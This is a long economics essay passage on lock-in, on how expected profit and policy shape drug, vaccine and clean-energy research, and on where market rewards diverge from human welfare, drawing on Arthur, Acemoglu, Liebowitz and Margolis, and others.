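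### When an early lead decides

In the cases so far, the better option lost because selection was weak or rewarded something else. W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that the better option can also lose when every buyer makes the best choice available.

His model applies to technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. Cars are an example, because each new owner gives garages more reason to stock the right fuel and parts. Suppose petrol and steam cars go on sale at the same time. Half of all drivers value a petrol car at 20 points and a steam car at 10, and the other half value them the opposite way. Each car is also worth one extra point for each car of its kind already sold. Drivers buy one at a time, in random order, and each chooses the car that is worth more to them at that moment.

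At first, drivers follow their own preferences, so the lead moves up and down at random. If steam gets more than 10 buyers ahead, its extra points outweigh the petrol lovers' preference, so every driver buys steam from then on and the lead can only grow. The same happens if petrol gets that far ahead. On average it takes 121 buyers for one side to get 11 ahead, and each side is equally likely to win. Someone who knew everything about the cars and the drivers' tastes could predict that one technology would take over, but not which. Without the extra points, each type of car would keep about half the market indefinitely.

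The two cars in this example are equally good, so it matters little overall which one wins. Arthur also gave a case in which it matters a great deal. All buyers are alike, and one technology is worth 10 points at the start and gains 1 point for every ten earlier adopters. The other is worth only 4 points at the start but gains 3 for every ten. The first buyer chooses the first technology, which makes it worth more to the next buyer, so everyone chooses it and nobody tries the other. With 100 earlier adopters, the first technology is worth 20 points, while the second would have been worth 34 with the same number.

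Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that someone could profit by preventing a loss of this size. Arthur assumed that nobody owned either technology, but in his example an owner of the neglected one could pay the first buyers to choose it. Making up the difference for the first twenty buyers would cost 63 points in total, after which people would choose it without help. The owner could then recover the money by charging later buyers, whose combined gains would be far larger. Whether a better technology can overcome a bad start therefore depends partly on rules such as patents, which give an owner a reason to cover the early losses. It also depends on somebody knowing in advance that the technology will improve so much.

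### The dispute over the keyboard

The best-known historical example is the layout of the typewriter keyboard, which Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Latham Sholes developed the layout around 1870, partly to stop the metal bars that carried the letters from jamming. Better machines soon made this unnecessary, but by then typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak and a colleague patented a rival layout in 1936. Hardly anyone switched to it, even though, according to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that the gain in speed would repay the cost of retraining a typist within ten days of full-time work.

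Liebowitz and Margolis checked this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). The Navy's report compared small groups of typists and measured their progress in ways that favoured the Dvorak layout. Dvorak was serving in the Navy as a time-and-motion expert and may have been involved in the tests. In a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak layout. They then improved less than typists who had practised on QWERTY for the same time. Dvorak's supporters have accused the director of that study of bias too. Later research on typing movements put the Dvorak layout's advantage at a few percent at most, which would hardly justify retraining.

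Liebowitz and Margolis also found that QWERTY faced plenty of competition in its early years, including speed contests between typists on different machines. They argue that persistence alone is not a market failure. A choice may last because changing it would cost more than it would bring, or it may look like a mistake only because we now know things that nobody knew then. In their view, the market fails when people knew about a better alternative and could have adopted it at a worthwhile cost, but didn't. They doubt that anyone has found a convincing case of this.

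David's critics have the better argument about how much typists lose by using the QWERTY keyboard, but his explanation of why the layout lasted survives their criticism. Typists around the world still use an arrangement that owes much to the mechanics of early typewriters, when a different one could have served them equally well. This is a counterexample to the view that competition leads every society to the same technology, although typists lost little in this case.

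Nuclear reactors may be a more expensive example of a head start deciding which design dominates. Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that designs cooled by ordinary water came to dominate largely because the US Navy had already developed one for submarines when utilities began to order power stations. Some engineers thought other designs would be better for generating electricity. Britain did build a series of gas-cooled reactors, many of them late and over budget, and Canada built reactors cooled by heavy water that still run today. But neither design had nearly as many orders to learn from, so we can't judge from their record how cheap they would have become with the same experience.

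## How far expected profit steers invention

The US Navy wanted its reactor for submarines, but companies do most of their research in the hope of profit. Economists have tried to measure how much that research changes when expected profit changes. They usually report this as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 percent change in another. If a market grows by 10 percent and firms launch 5 percent more products for it, the elasticity of new products to market size is 0.5.

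### Separating the market from the drug

Types of medicine with high sales tend to attract many new drugs. Companies might be choosing to develop drugs where sales are high, but a good drug also creates its own sales, and a scientific breakthrough can increase both sales and research. Jacob Schmookler showed in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that invention and sales rise together, and argued that invention mostly follows sales. The correlation would have looked much the same if sales had followed invention. To tell which explanation is right, economists need a change in demand that research did not cause, which Bryan and Williams (2021) describe in *Innovation* as quite challenging to isolate.

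In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used the ageing of the American population to test whether market size affects drug research. As the baby boomers grew older, the markets for drugs that young people take shrank and those for drugs that middle-aged people take grew. Drug research had not caused these population changes, so they helped separate the effect of market size on research from the effect of research on market size.

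Acemoglu and Linn worked out how much each age group spent on each type of drug, then held those amounts fixed per person while the population changed. Suppose 100 million people under forty spend $10 each a year on one type of drug, and 100 million older people spend $40 each. The market is worth $5 billion. If 10 million people move from the younger group to the older one, it grows by 6 percent, to $5.3 billion, although spending per person in each group is the same. Acemoglu and Linn call this measure the potential market, and it cannot grow merely because somebody has invented a better drug.

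Their theory leaves room for science as well as profit. A company with the best drug for a disease earns a profit of π a year until a rival replaces it. If rivals invent new drugs at a rate of n a year and the interest rate is r, the drug is worth π/(r + n) to its owner. Suppose each dollar of research yields δ new drugs on average. Companies keep adding research until an extra dollar brings in only a dollar, which gives:

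n = δπ − r

If a new drug takes $1 billion of research on average and earns $100 million a year, and the interest rate is 5 percent, then n is 0.05, or one new drug every twenty years. Doubling the profit raises n to 0.15, or three drugs every twenty years. Halving the original $100 million reduces n to zero, so a disease with too small a market gets no research, like treatment B without its top-up. If science makes the disease easier to treat and δ doubles, the effect on n is the same as doubling the profit. We therefore can't tell from the theory which of the two matters more in practice.

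Acemoglu and Linn compared 33 categories of drugs from 1970 to 2000. A 1 percent larger potential market was associated with about 6 percent more new drugs, but this figure includes generics, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. The increase was about 4 percent for non-generic drugs and 4 to 6 percent for drugs with a new active ingredient.

Drugs with new ingredients responded most to the size of the market five years later. Since a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, companies seem to have started work 10 to 20 years before the customers reached the right age. This is plausible, because the number of forty-year-olds today can be used to predict how many people will be sixty in twenty years. Starting earlier would be risky, because a rival could improve on the drug before the market had grown.

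The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The response for all new drugs was 4 to 6 percent in Acemoglu and Linn's 2003 working paper and 7 to 10 percent in their January 2004 draft. In the published version, leaving out antibiotics reduces the estimate for non-generic drugs from 3.8 to 1.7, which is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Giving every category equal weight does much the same. But the estimate hardly changes after adjusting for public research grants or for the years of life lost to each group of diseases, so neither explains the result.

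### Why another estimate is so much smaller

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, estimated an elasticity of only 0.23. They calculated that supporting the invention of one more drug takes an additional $2.5 billion in revenue over a drug's lifetime, equivalent to about $200 million a year for twenty years.

| | Acemoglu and Linn | Dubois and colleagues |
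|---|---|---|
| Drugs counted | Approvals in the United States | New active ingredients on sale in any of 14 countries |
| Period | Approvals from 1970 to 2000 | Patents from 1977 to 2007 |
| Measure of the market | What people would spend if each age group kept its habits | Lifetime sales of the new drugs |
| Source of changes in demand | Ages and incomes of Americans | Population, deaths by disease and national income |
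| Response to a 1 percent larger market | About 4 percent more non-generic drugs | 0.23 percent more new ingredients |

Much of the gap comes from how the market is measured. In separate data, Acemoglu and Linn found that use of a category of drugs rose by about 4 percent for every 1 percent growth in its potential market. If that holds generally, the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to actual sales, an elasticity of about 1. But they point out that use may have risen partly because new drugs had appeared. If so, converting to actual sales brings back the reverse causation that they had used population ageing to avoid.

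A calculation in dollars also supports the lower figure. The average category had sales of $3.9 billion a year and ten non-generic approvals every five years, so by Acemoglu and Linn's estimate, a 2.5 percent larger market should bring one extra drug. They value the additional sales at $97.5 million a year, or about $1.5 billion over the fifteen years that a typical drug sells, and compare this with a development cost of around $800 million. But if the market stays larger, their estimate implies an extra drug every five years, so the $1.5 billion has to cover the development of three drugs and falls well short. If actual sales grow four times as much as the potential market, the extra revenue is $390 million a year, or nearly $2 billion for each extra drug, which is not far from the $2.5 billion that Dubois and colleagues calculated.

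Dubois and colleagues explain the difference between an elasticity of 1 and one of 0.23 with a model in which similar drugs compete for patients. In its simplest form, if the number of patients quadruples, the number of drugs only doubles, because competition halves the price. Total sales also double, so the number of drugs keeps pace with sales. It falls behind sales only if each new drug costs more to develop than the last. This could happen because companies have already found the easy drugs, or because regulators ask for larger trials. Dubois and colleagues consider an elasticity of 4 implausible, since it would mean that inventing drugs becomes cheaper as companies invent more of them.

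Their own figure is also uncertain. They averaged separate estimates for different classes of drug, and when they assumed instead that all classes respond equally, they got about 0.10. They also had only eleven years of sales data and had to estimate sales for the rest of each drug's life. Two of them belonged to a research institute that Pfizer supported, but a drug company would hardly want a low elasticity, because it suggests that price controls do little harm to research. Most earlier estimates were around 0.5. For sales that companies can expect, an elasticity between 0.2 and 1 fits this evidence better than 4 does.

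### Paying for more vaccines

An aging population can change the reward for research, but governments can also change it directly. Companies might ignore such changes because a policy may not last as long as the research takes, and because a government can press for a lower price once a company has paid for the research.

In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Finkelstein (2004) studied three American policies that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. In 1986 Congress protected manufacturers from lawsuits over certain childhood vaccines. In 1991 federal health officials recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people, began paying for flu vaccinations. All three policies were meant to get more people vaccinated with existing products, and Finkelstein found no sign that new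 technology had prompted the policies.

Vaccine research was growing anyway, so she compared these six diseases with others that the policies did not affect. She estimates that the policies caused a 2.5-fold increase in new clinical trials for the six diseases. Each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue led to about 6 cents a year of extra investment. The increase in trials began roughly a year after each policy, which is about how long companies say they need to set up a trial.

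She found no effect on animal testing or patents, which come earlier in development, although her data on those stages are poorer. This suggests that the policies led companies to test ideas they already had rather than look for new ones. The main weakness is the small number of cases. Trials rose clearly for only four of the six diseases, and all six already had a vaccine, so the results provide little evidence about diseases that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

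Trials may also respond more strongly to market size than finished drugs do. Dubois and colleagues report that Blume-Kohout and Sood studied Medicare's later decision to subsidise prescription drugs and found that early-stage trials increased by 2.8 percent for every 1 percent growth in the market. If companies respond to a larger market by testing less promising drugs, a smaller share of trials will succeed, and the number of useful drugs will grow more slowly than the number of trials.

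The advance purchase commitment for pneumococcal vaccine has a similar limitation to Finkelstein's cases, because the first vaccines it paid for were already in late-stage trials. A better test is whether it attracted new developers. The Serum Institute of India began developing a pneumococcal vaccine in 2008, a year after donors made their pledge. It won the World Health Organization's approval in 2019 and offered the vaccine to poor countries for $2 a dose, below the scheme's ceiling of $3.50. The commitment gave it a market to aim for, but the Gates Foundation also paid for much of the development through grants, so it is impossible to tell how much the promised sales contributed.

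### Patents that run out during testing

A patent lasts twenty years from the date of application, and drug companies usually apply before they test a drug on patients. A treatment that takes five years to test has fifteen years of protection left when sales begin, while one that takes fifteen years has five. If both earn $100 million a year under patent, the first brings in $1.5 billion and the second $500 million, even if patients value them equally.

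Some cancer treatments take much longer to test than others. In 2011 doctors reported that a drug for advanced prostate cancer extended patients' lives, after a median follow-up of 12.8 months. The same year, another group reported a benefit from treating prostate cancer that had not spread, but the median follow-up was 9.1 years. People with early cancer live longer, so it takes longer to find out whether a treatment saves them.

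In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) found less research on drugs for groups of patients whose treatments take longer to bring to market. For example, cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body had roughly twice as many trials as cancers that had not spread.

Early and late cancers differ in other ways that could explain this. Dying patients may be more willing to try an unproven drug, or scientists may find late cancers easier to study. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at blood cancers, where regulators often accept laboratory measurements as evidence instead of waiting to see who survives. Trials can then be short even for patients with good prospects, and the shortage of research on those patients largely disappears. The link between long trials and low investment is also weaker for publicly funded trials.

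This is good evidence that delay itself discourages private research. How much patent law contributes is less clear. Budish and colleagues point out that companies may also be too impatient, and an impatient company would avoid long trials even if its patent began on the day of its first sale. Changing the length of patents for some cancers and not others would separate the two explanations, but nobody has done this.

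### Fuel prices and cleaner cars

Prices can also change which features engineers work on. Acemoglu and Linn describe research by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins on air conditioners sold at Sears, an American department store. The air conditioners became much cheaper between 1960 and 1980, but not much more efficient. After energy prices rose, their efficiency improved greatly between 1980 and 1990, while they became hardly any cheaper. This is consistent with engineers responding to prices, but it is a single change over time, and other things changed too.

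Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) made a better comparison in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, using patents on clean cars (electric, hybrid and hydrogen) and on petrol and diesel engines. Fuel prices differ between countries, largely because of tax, and car companies sell in different places. Suppose fuel costs $1 a litre in America and $2 in Germany, and the German price then rises by 10 percent. The average fuel price across a company's markets rises by about 3 percent if four-fifths of its business is in America, and by about 9 percent if four-fifths is in Germany. If the company that sells mostly in Germany then files more clean patents than the other, a worldwide trend can't explain the difference.

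A 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and about 6 percent fewer patents on combustion engines. Higher prices therefore moved some research from combustion engines to clean technology. The main weakness is that countries with high fuel taxes may also have other policies that favour clean cars, and researchers can only allow for the policies they can measure. Aghion and colleagues also had to infer where each company expected to sell from where it had patented in the past. The results cover only patents, so they do not show how many people ended up driving cleaner cars.

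Companies that had worked on clean cars were also more likely to keep doing so, and the same was true of combustion engines. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, builds this kind of path dependence into a model in which scientists choose between two technologies. In one version, doubling the number of scientists working on a technology quadruples the number of new ideas for it, because each scientist benefits from the others' work. A tax that moves some scientists to clean cars then makes clean cars a better field for the next scientist, so a temporary change in prices could have a lasting effect.

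### American drug prices

The largest current test of how prices affect research began in 2022, when the Inflation Reduction Act allowed Medicare to negotiate the prices of some of its most expensive drugs. The first negotiated prices took effect in January 2026. A company that expects a lower price has less reason to develop a drug, but forecasts of how much drug development will fall differ widely.

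The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would prevent about 13 of the 1,300 new drugs expected over thirty years. Tomas Philipson and Troy Durie, economists at the University of Chicago, had predicted 135 fewer drugs by 2039 under an earlier version of the bill. They expected revenue to fall by 12 percent and research spending by 18.5 percent, which implies that spending has an elasticity of about 1.5 with respect to revenue. If the number of new drugs instead has an elasticity of 0.23, a 12 percent loss of revenue would reduce it by less than 3 percent.

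Zheng, Patterson and Campbell (2025), in *The Inflation Reduction Act and Drug Development*, reported that after the law passed, companies started over a third fewer trials each month on drugs already on the market. These trials test new uses, and the law makes them less attractive because the countdown to price negotiation starts when a drug is first approved. But the three researchers worked for the National Pharmaceutical Council, which drug companies fund. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and the surge of pandemic research was ending, so comparing trials before and after the law can't isolate its effect.

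Counts of new drugs will take years to show whether the law affects drug development, because most drugs approved in 2026 come from research that began long before the law. Comparing types of drug may give an earlier answer. Negotiated prices can apply nine years after approval for most pills but only after thirteen years for biologics, which are made from living cells. If the law affects development, research should shift from pills to biologics.

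In 2012 the companies that manage American drug insurance began refusing to cover some new drugs when adequate substitutes existed. Agha, Kim and Li (2022) found in *Insurance Design and Pharmaceutical Innovation* that drug companies then cut back research on the types of drug most at risk of exclusion. The cuts were concentrated in drugs that added little to existing treatments.

### What profit does not steer

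Even companies that look for profit often find something they weren't looking for. Viagra came out of research on high blood pressure and angina. Dubois and colleagues give the example of Ardea Biosciences, which discovered by accident that a drug it was developing for AIDS might work against gout. Expected profit then led the company to switch to gout, where it hoped for sales of $1 billion a year.

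Profit also depends on science that companies did not pay for. In 2004 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, spent $28.5 billion, while members of the American drug industry's trade association reported spending about $40 billion. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) found in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. In the formula for new drugs, public research raises δ, which makes it worthwhile for companies to pursue drugs they would otherwise have ignored.

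*What Drives Innovation?* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2022) compared the number of clinical trials for different diseases and found that a disease with a 10 percent larger market had about 5 percent more trials (an elasticity of about one half). Covid-19 had 7 to 20 times as many trials as this relationship predicts, and public institutions ran about 70 percent of them. Many of the researchers had no product to sell, though money still mattered, since governments had promised to buy vaccines in advance.

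Scientists also have their own ideas about what is worth studying. Kyle Myers estimated in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) that it takes a substantial amount of grant money to persuade them to change topic even slightly. Acemoglu and Linn mention that important developments in computing happened even though many of the people involved expected to sell only a handful of personal computers. Acemoglu suggests that prestige has a similar influence on AI. He argues that many researchers most admire systems that match human performance, which draws effort towards automation and away from tools that help people do their work. He does not try to measure this effect, because it is hard to tell a fashionable research direction from a promising one.

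### What follows for competition and for rules

The ageing of the baby boomers supports the premise, shared by both views, that companies do more research where they expect more profit, but it doesn't show which view is right. The timing of the research is more informative. Vaccine companies started new trials about a year after a policy changed, and drug companies prepared for customers who were still a decade or more away. Markets take far longer than a year to drive out firms that make bad choices, so the companies must have responded to forecasts. Profit can therefore steer research even where selection is weak, provided that managers and investors want it and can foresee it.

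The policy studies favour the rules view, at least over periods of years. When Medicare began to pay for the flu vaccine, vaccine trials increased, although nobody had discovered a new way to prevent flu. Insurers, patent law and fuel taxes also seem to have changed which projects companies chose while the underlying science stayed much the same. These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that competition leaves only one workable path.

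Barnett and his co-authors could reply that these rules changed only when each product arrived. None of the studies covers a long enough period to rule this out. The path dependence in car patents gives some reason to doubt it, because companies that turn to one technology become less likely to return to the other. But the data cover only a few decades of one industry, and electric cars have since spread to many countries with very different fuel taxes.

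Money has only a weak effect on invention where the science is hard, which is another limit on the rules view. At an elasticity of 0.23, a government that doubled the sales of a class of drugs would get only about 17 percent more new drugs in that class. In Finkelstein's study, higher rewards had no detectable effect on the early research that a disease without any vaccine would need.

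## Where market rewards and human values come apart

If profit influences research even weakly, it matters how closely profit follows benefit. Acemoglu gives an example in which spending is a poor guide to benefit. In the 2010s, Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, although no well-established studies show that the supplements work.

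A product can earn more or less than it is worth for four reasons. Buyers with more money have more influence on demand. Prices leave out externalities. High markups attract researchers to products that may not be the most useful. And people buy things that they later regret or wish nobody had. Each cause needs its own remedy. For example, giving poor patients money would help them buy medicine, but it wouldn't reduce carbon emissions or help people use their phones less.

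### Patients and farmers with little to spend

Willingness to pay depends on income, so companies have more reason to study the illnesses of rich patients than those of poor ones, and medical research does favour the diseases of rich countries. According to The Dish's *The Drug Developed World* (2014), James Evans and colleagues at the University of Chicago examined about 4 million medical studies. They multiplied each disease's toll in a country by the country's wealth, and found 3 to 5 percent more articles on a disease for every $10 billion lost to it. Research also followed local need, as researchers published nearly 75 percent more on a disease for every 10 million years of life their country lost to it, according to UChicago News' *Analysis finds less research attention given to diseases of the poor*. Since rich countries do most of the world's research, their illnesses get most of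 the attention. Acemoglu reports that he and three colleagues similarly found that global medical research responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones.

Customers' spending power can't be the whole explanation, because universities and hospitals write many of these articles and have nothing to sell. Evans thinks researchers respond to the illnesses they see around them, including "Grandma's problems". Yegros and colleagues found that public research also concentrates on diseases that weigh more heavily on rich countries, and that scientists in middle-income countries receive more citations for studying those diseases, which may draw them away from their own patients' illnesses. Much of the bias would therefore probably remain if rich governments took over all the research that companies now do. The bias may be shrinking, though. *Medical research responds better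 to disease burden and health shocks*, which covers 204 countries and territories from 1990 to 2021, finds that research now follows disease burden more closely but that global disparities persist.

Farming has the same problem, and economists have estimated the resulting losses. American maize growers lose so much to the corn rootworm that they call it the billion-dollar bug, and seed companies have engineered maize that is toxic to it. Those varieties work less well against the maize stalk borer, which destroys about a tenth of Kenya's maize crop each year. Moscona and Sastry (2022), in *Inappropriate Technology*, checked whether this example is typical. They compiled the known range of every recorded crop pest and disease, then measured how much the threats to each crop differ between each pair of countries.

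Patents concentrated on pests found in rich countries that do a lot of research. For the typical crop and pair of countries, differences in pests reduced the transfer of new plant varieties by 30 percent. Countries also grew less of a crop if its local pests differed from those in the leading research countries. This pattern held after Moscona and Sastry adjusted for soil and climate, and it held between states within India and Brazil, which suggests that it didn't arise just because some places are bad for some crops. The pattern also changed during the Green Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s, when donors paid for crop breeding in the tropics. Production then grew in places whose pests resembled those near the new breeding centres.

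Moscona and Sastry estimate that this mismatch reduces the world's agricultural productivity by 58 percent. Acemoglu restates the result more cautiously, as a possible 58 percent increase in output from better-targeted research; undoing a 58 percent reduction would take a 138 percent increase. Both figures rest on a scenario that Moscona and Sastry call intentionally extreme, in which scientists know as much about every neglected pest as they do about the rootworm. The estimate covers only the gain in productivity, not the cost of the research, which donors would have to pay. In a 2025 version, Moscona and Sastry attribute 15 to 20 percent of the differences in farm productivity between countries to the mismatch.

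Poor farmers' lack of money only partly explains why breeders neglect the pests that affect them. In Moscona and Sastry's model, breeders work on local pests largely because they have local test fields and knowledge. A Kenyan farmer with an American income would be a better customer, but might still be far from a well-equipped laboratory.

### How a small gap grows

Externalities and markups can distort research even if everyone has the same income. In Acemoglu's model, two technologies do similar jobs, such as petrol and electric engines. Scientists work on whichever pays better. As one technology advances, its output becomes cheaper and further inventions in it earn less, so scientists stop switching once both pay the same.

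Acemoglu compares this outcome with what a planner would choose who cared about everyone's welfare and could reassign scientists, but could not change prices or taxes. Let n be the amount of technology 2 divided by the amount of technology 1. Then:

n(best) / n(market) = [ (µ₁/µ₂) · (1 + µ₂)/(1 + µ₁) · (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁) ]^(σ/(1 − δσ))

Here µ is a technology's markup, and τ is the harm it does to outsiders as a share of its contribution to output. The term σ measures how easily the inputs used with one technology can replace those used with the other, and δ measures path dependence, or how much past work in a field helps the next scientist there. If the ratio is 1, the market produces the best mix. If it is 0.5, the market produces twice as much of technology 2, relative to technology 1, as it should.

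The bracketed term is the original gap between private and social return, and the exponent determines how much that gap grows. If technology 2 does harm equal to 10 percent of its contribution, technology 1 does none, and the markups are equal, the bracketed term is 0.9.

| Substitutability (σ) | Path dependence (δ) | Exponent | Best mix relative to the market's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
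| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.35 |

Falling prices do less to limit research in the leading technology when its rival is a close substitute. If petrol and electric cars are close substitutes, petrol engines can take over much of the market without becoming much cheaper, so scientists keep working on them. Path dependence also draws research to the leading field. If δσ exceeds 1, falling prices can't offset these effects, so all the research ends up in one technology and the formula no longer applies.

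A company with a markup of µ keeps µ/(1 + µ) of each sale as profit. Acemoglu estimates that American companies that treat people who are already ill have an average markup of 170 percent, compared with 46 percent for companies in prevention, such as vaccine makers and diagnostics firms. On $100 of sales, treatment companies therefore earn $63 above the cost of production, while prevention companies earn $32. A scientist looking for profit will therefore favour treatment even if prevention would do as much good per dollar spent.

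Insurance rules explain part of this difference, and so does the timing of the purchase. A small example illustrates the argument of Michael Kremer and Christopher Snyder, whose work Acemoglu cites. Suppose 100 people face a disease that each would pay $100 to avoid. Twenty of them are certain to catch it, and the other 80 each have a 25 percent chance. A company with a cure can sell it for $100 to each of the 40 people who fall ill, earning $4,000. A company with an equally effective vaccine has to sell it earlier, while people's risks still differ. It can charge everyone $25 and earn $2,500, or charge the 20 people at high risk $100 and earn $2,000. If everyone buys the vaccine, it prevents every case the cure would have treated, but it earns $1,500 less.

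### Estimates for three industries

Acemoglu used data from earlier studies to estimate σ and δ for automation, medicine and energy, then combined them with rough figures for externalities and markups.

| | Automation against other technology | Curative against preventive medicine | Dirty against clean energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the gap | Harm to workers, 7 percent | Markups of 170 and 46 percent | Carbon damage within the United States, 13 percent |
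| Best mix relative to the market's | 0.82 | 0.43 to 0.45 | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| Welfare loss | About 1 percent of consumption | 5 to 6 percent of health consumption | 2 to 3 percent of consumption |

Acemoglu's estimate for automation starts from evidence that workers who lose their jobs later earn about 15 percent less. He treats this as a loss that employers ignore when they buy a robot, and multiplies it by an estimate of how many jobs robots displace. The resulting harm is only 7 percent, but it enters his model with an exponent of nearly 3, so the best mix of technology has 18 percent less automation, relative to other technology, than the market produces. If only half of workers suffer such losses, the reduction is 9 percent and the welfare loss only 0.2 percent.

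The best policy for energy research depends on whether Americans should care about damage to other countries. The calculation assumes that each tonne of carbon dioxide does $185 of damage, of which only about $26 falls on the United States. If the planner counts only American losses, the harm equals 13 percent of what dirty technology contributes, which supports a moderate correction. Counting the whole world's losses raises the harm to 94 percent, and the best policy is then to stop nearly all research on dirty technology.

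Acemoglu's second estimate for medicine ignores markups and compares health gains directly. Across 71 new technologies, preventive ones added about 60 percent more quality-adjusted life years (years of life, weighted by how healthy they are) per dollar. In the published article, Acemoglu writes that this approach implies an even larger distortion, but the table shows a ratio of 0.58 to 0.59, which is closer to the ideal of 1 than the figure based on markups. Only the welfare loss is larger, at 17 to 18 percent. The formula also gives about 0.58, so the error is probably in the sentence rather than the table.

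Acemoglu asks readers to treat all these results with ample caution, because σ and δ are uncertain and the figures for externalities and markups are even more uncertain. No detailed data separate preventive from curative research, so he estimated σ and δ for medicine from how the number of articles on each disease responds to its burden. These estimates could be wrong if scientists move between two diseases more or less easily than between preventing a disease and curing it. The markups come from company accounts that do not separate one product line from another. The energy estimates use patents for cars and provide little evidence about power stations.

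Under other statistical assumptions, the ratio for automation falls as low as 0.34, and the ratio for energy ranges from 0.37 to 0.74. All of these ratios are below 1 because Acemoglu assumes that one technology does more harm, and under that assumption the formula always implies that the market produces too much of it. The data help determine the size of the excess. Someone who thinks that automation does workers no net harm, because it lowers prices and creates other jobs, would reject the assumption and therefore the result.

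### Would governments choose better?

Even if markets misdirect research, governments might do worse. Acemoglu considers this objection valid, and his working paper cites plenty of evidence for it. Recent Chinese subsidies, for instance, did not make the companies that received them more productive. The US Defense Department's traditional research contracts have become less effective, while contracts that left the topic more open produced more successful innovations.

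He proposes that companies and scientists still decide which ideas to try, while officials correct only for distortions they can measure without special technical knowledge, such as pollution or a large difference in markups. For example, a government can know that burning petrol does damage that drivers don't pay for without knowing which battery design will succeed.

Measurement is a good answer to the worry about picking winners, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. The choice between $26 and $185 a tonne is political, and companies will lobby over it. Acemoglu acknowledges that corruption and politics have spoiled much industrial policy, and that interest groups have often blocked new technology to protect their own income. A government that subsidised prevention could end up funding the best-connected firms for anything they labelled preventive. The case for intervening is therefore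 strongest where the estimated distortion is large and hard to dispute, which fits carbon emissions better than automation.

### Purchases that buyers regret

The argument so far has assumed that people are glad of what they buy, which is not always true. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, found that members on a monthly contract of more than $70 went about four times a month. They paid over $17 a visit, when they could have bought passes at $10 a visit. Most had apparently expected to go more often. The gym's revenue reflected how often members hoped to go, so it would have been a poor guide to how much they valued exercise.

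People sometimes know what a product gives them and still wish it did not exist. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues (2023) studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* through experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much each student would pay, or need to be paid, if the other participants at their university gave it up too.

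The average TikTok user wanted $59 to quit alone for four weeks, but would have paid $28 for everyone on campus to quit, herself included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. The two TikTok answers together suggest that, compared with a campus without TikTok, she is $28 worse off when she and everyone else use it, and $87 worse off when she alone stays away. She uses the app to avoid the larger loss. The $59 is the difference between the two losses, so an economist who saw only that figure would wrongly conclude that TikTok was worth $59 to her.

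Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that 64 percent of active TikTok users and 48 percent of active Instagram users are worse off because the platform exists. About a third of TikTok's users and half of Instagram's are not, and a ban would take something from them. The estimates come from students, who may fear missing out more than older people do, and cover four weeks on one campus. A permanent, worldwide shutdown would also affect people who earn a living on the platforms.

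Competition does little to help people out of such a trap. A rival that offered a less absorbing app would have to persuade whole groups of friends to move at once, and each of them would lose by moving first. Defenders of markets can fairly reply that the harm each user does to those who stay away is an externality, which economists already know how to treat. But companies and investors see only a very popular product, and someone who used revenue or hours of use to decide what to build next would build more of it.

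Social media also raises the problem of self-control. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid some people to use their phones less and let others set limits on their own use. They estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. The estimate depends on a model of habit formation, but many participants used the limits without being paid to, which is hard to explain if they were content with how they spent their time.

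### Do markets change what people value?

All these comparisons assume that people's values exist before the market responds to them. Samuel Bowles (1998) challenged this in *Endogenous Preferences*, arguing that markets and other economic institutions influence people's tastes, habits and moral norms as well as distributing goods. For example, a reputation for generosity is much more useful in a village where neighbours depend on each other for years than among strangers who trade only once, so parents may put less effort into teaching generosity where most trade is between strangers. If Bowles is right, market demand partly reflects preferences that markets helped form, so agreement between demand and people's values is weaker evidence that markets serve people well.

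Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) gave the best-known example in *A Fine Is a Price*. They observed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with the children when parents came late. After four weeks, six of the centres began to charge 10 shekels, about $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose and settled at about twice the original level. It stayed there when the centres dropped the fine, twelve weeks after introducing it. At the four centres that never had a fine, lateness hardly changed.

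Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse. The fine for late collection turned it into a service with a low price. The fine itself seems to have created much of the demand that an observer would have inferred from the parents' behaviour.

A fine of 200 shekels instead of 10 would probably have brought everyone in on time, but that doesn't explain why a small fine produced more lateness than no fine, or why the effect outlasted it. Another explanation is that parents had feared the centre would expel a child who was often collected late, and the small fixed charge showed them that nothing so serious would happen. If so, the fine changed their beliefs about the consequences without changing their values. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it covers only ten centres over twenty weeks.

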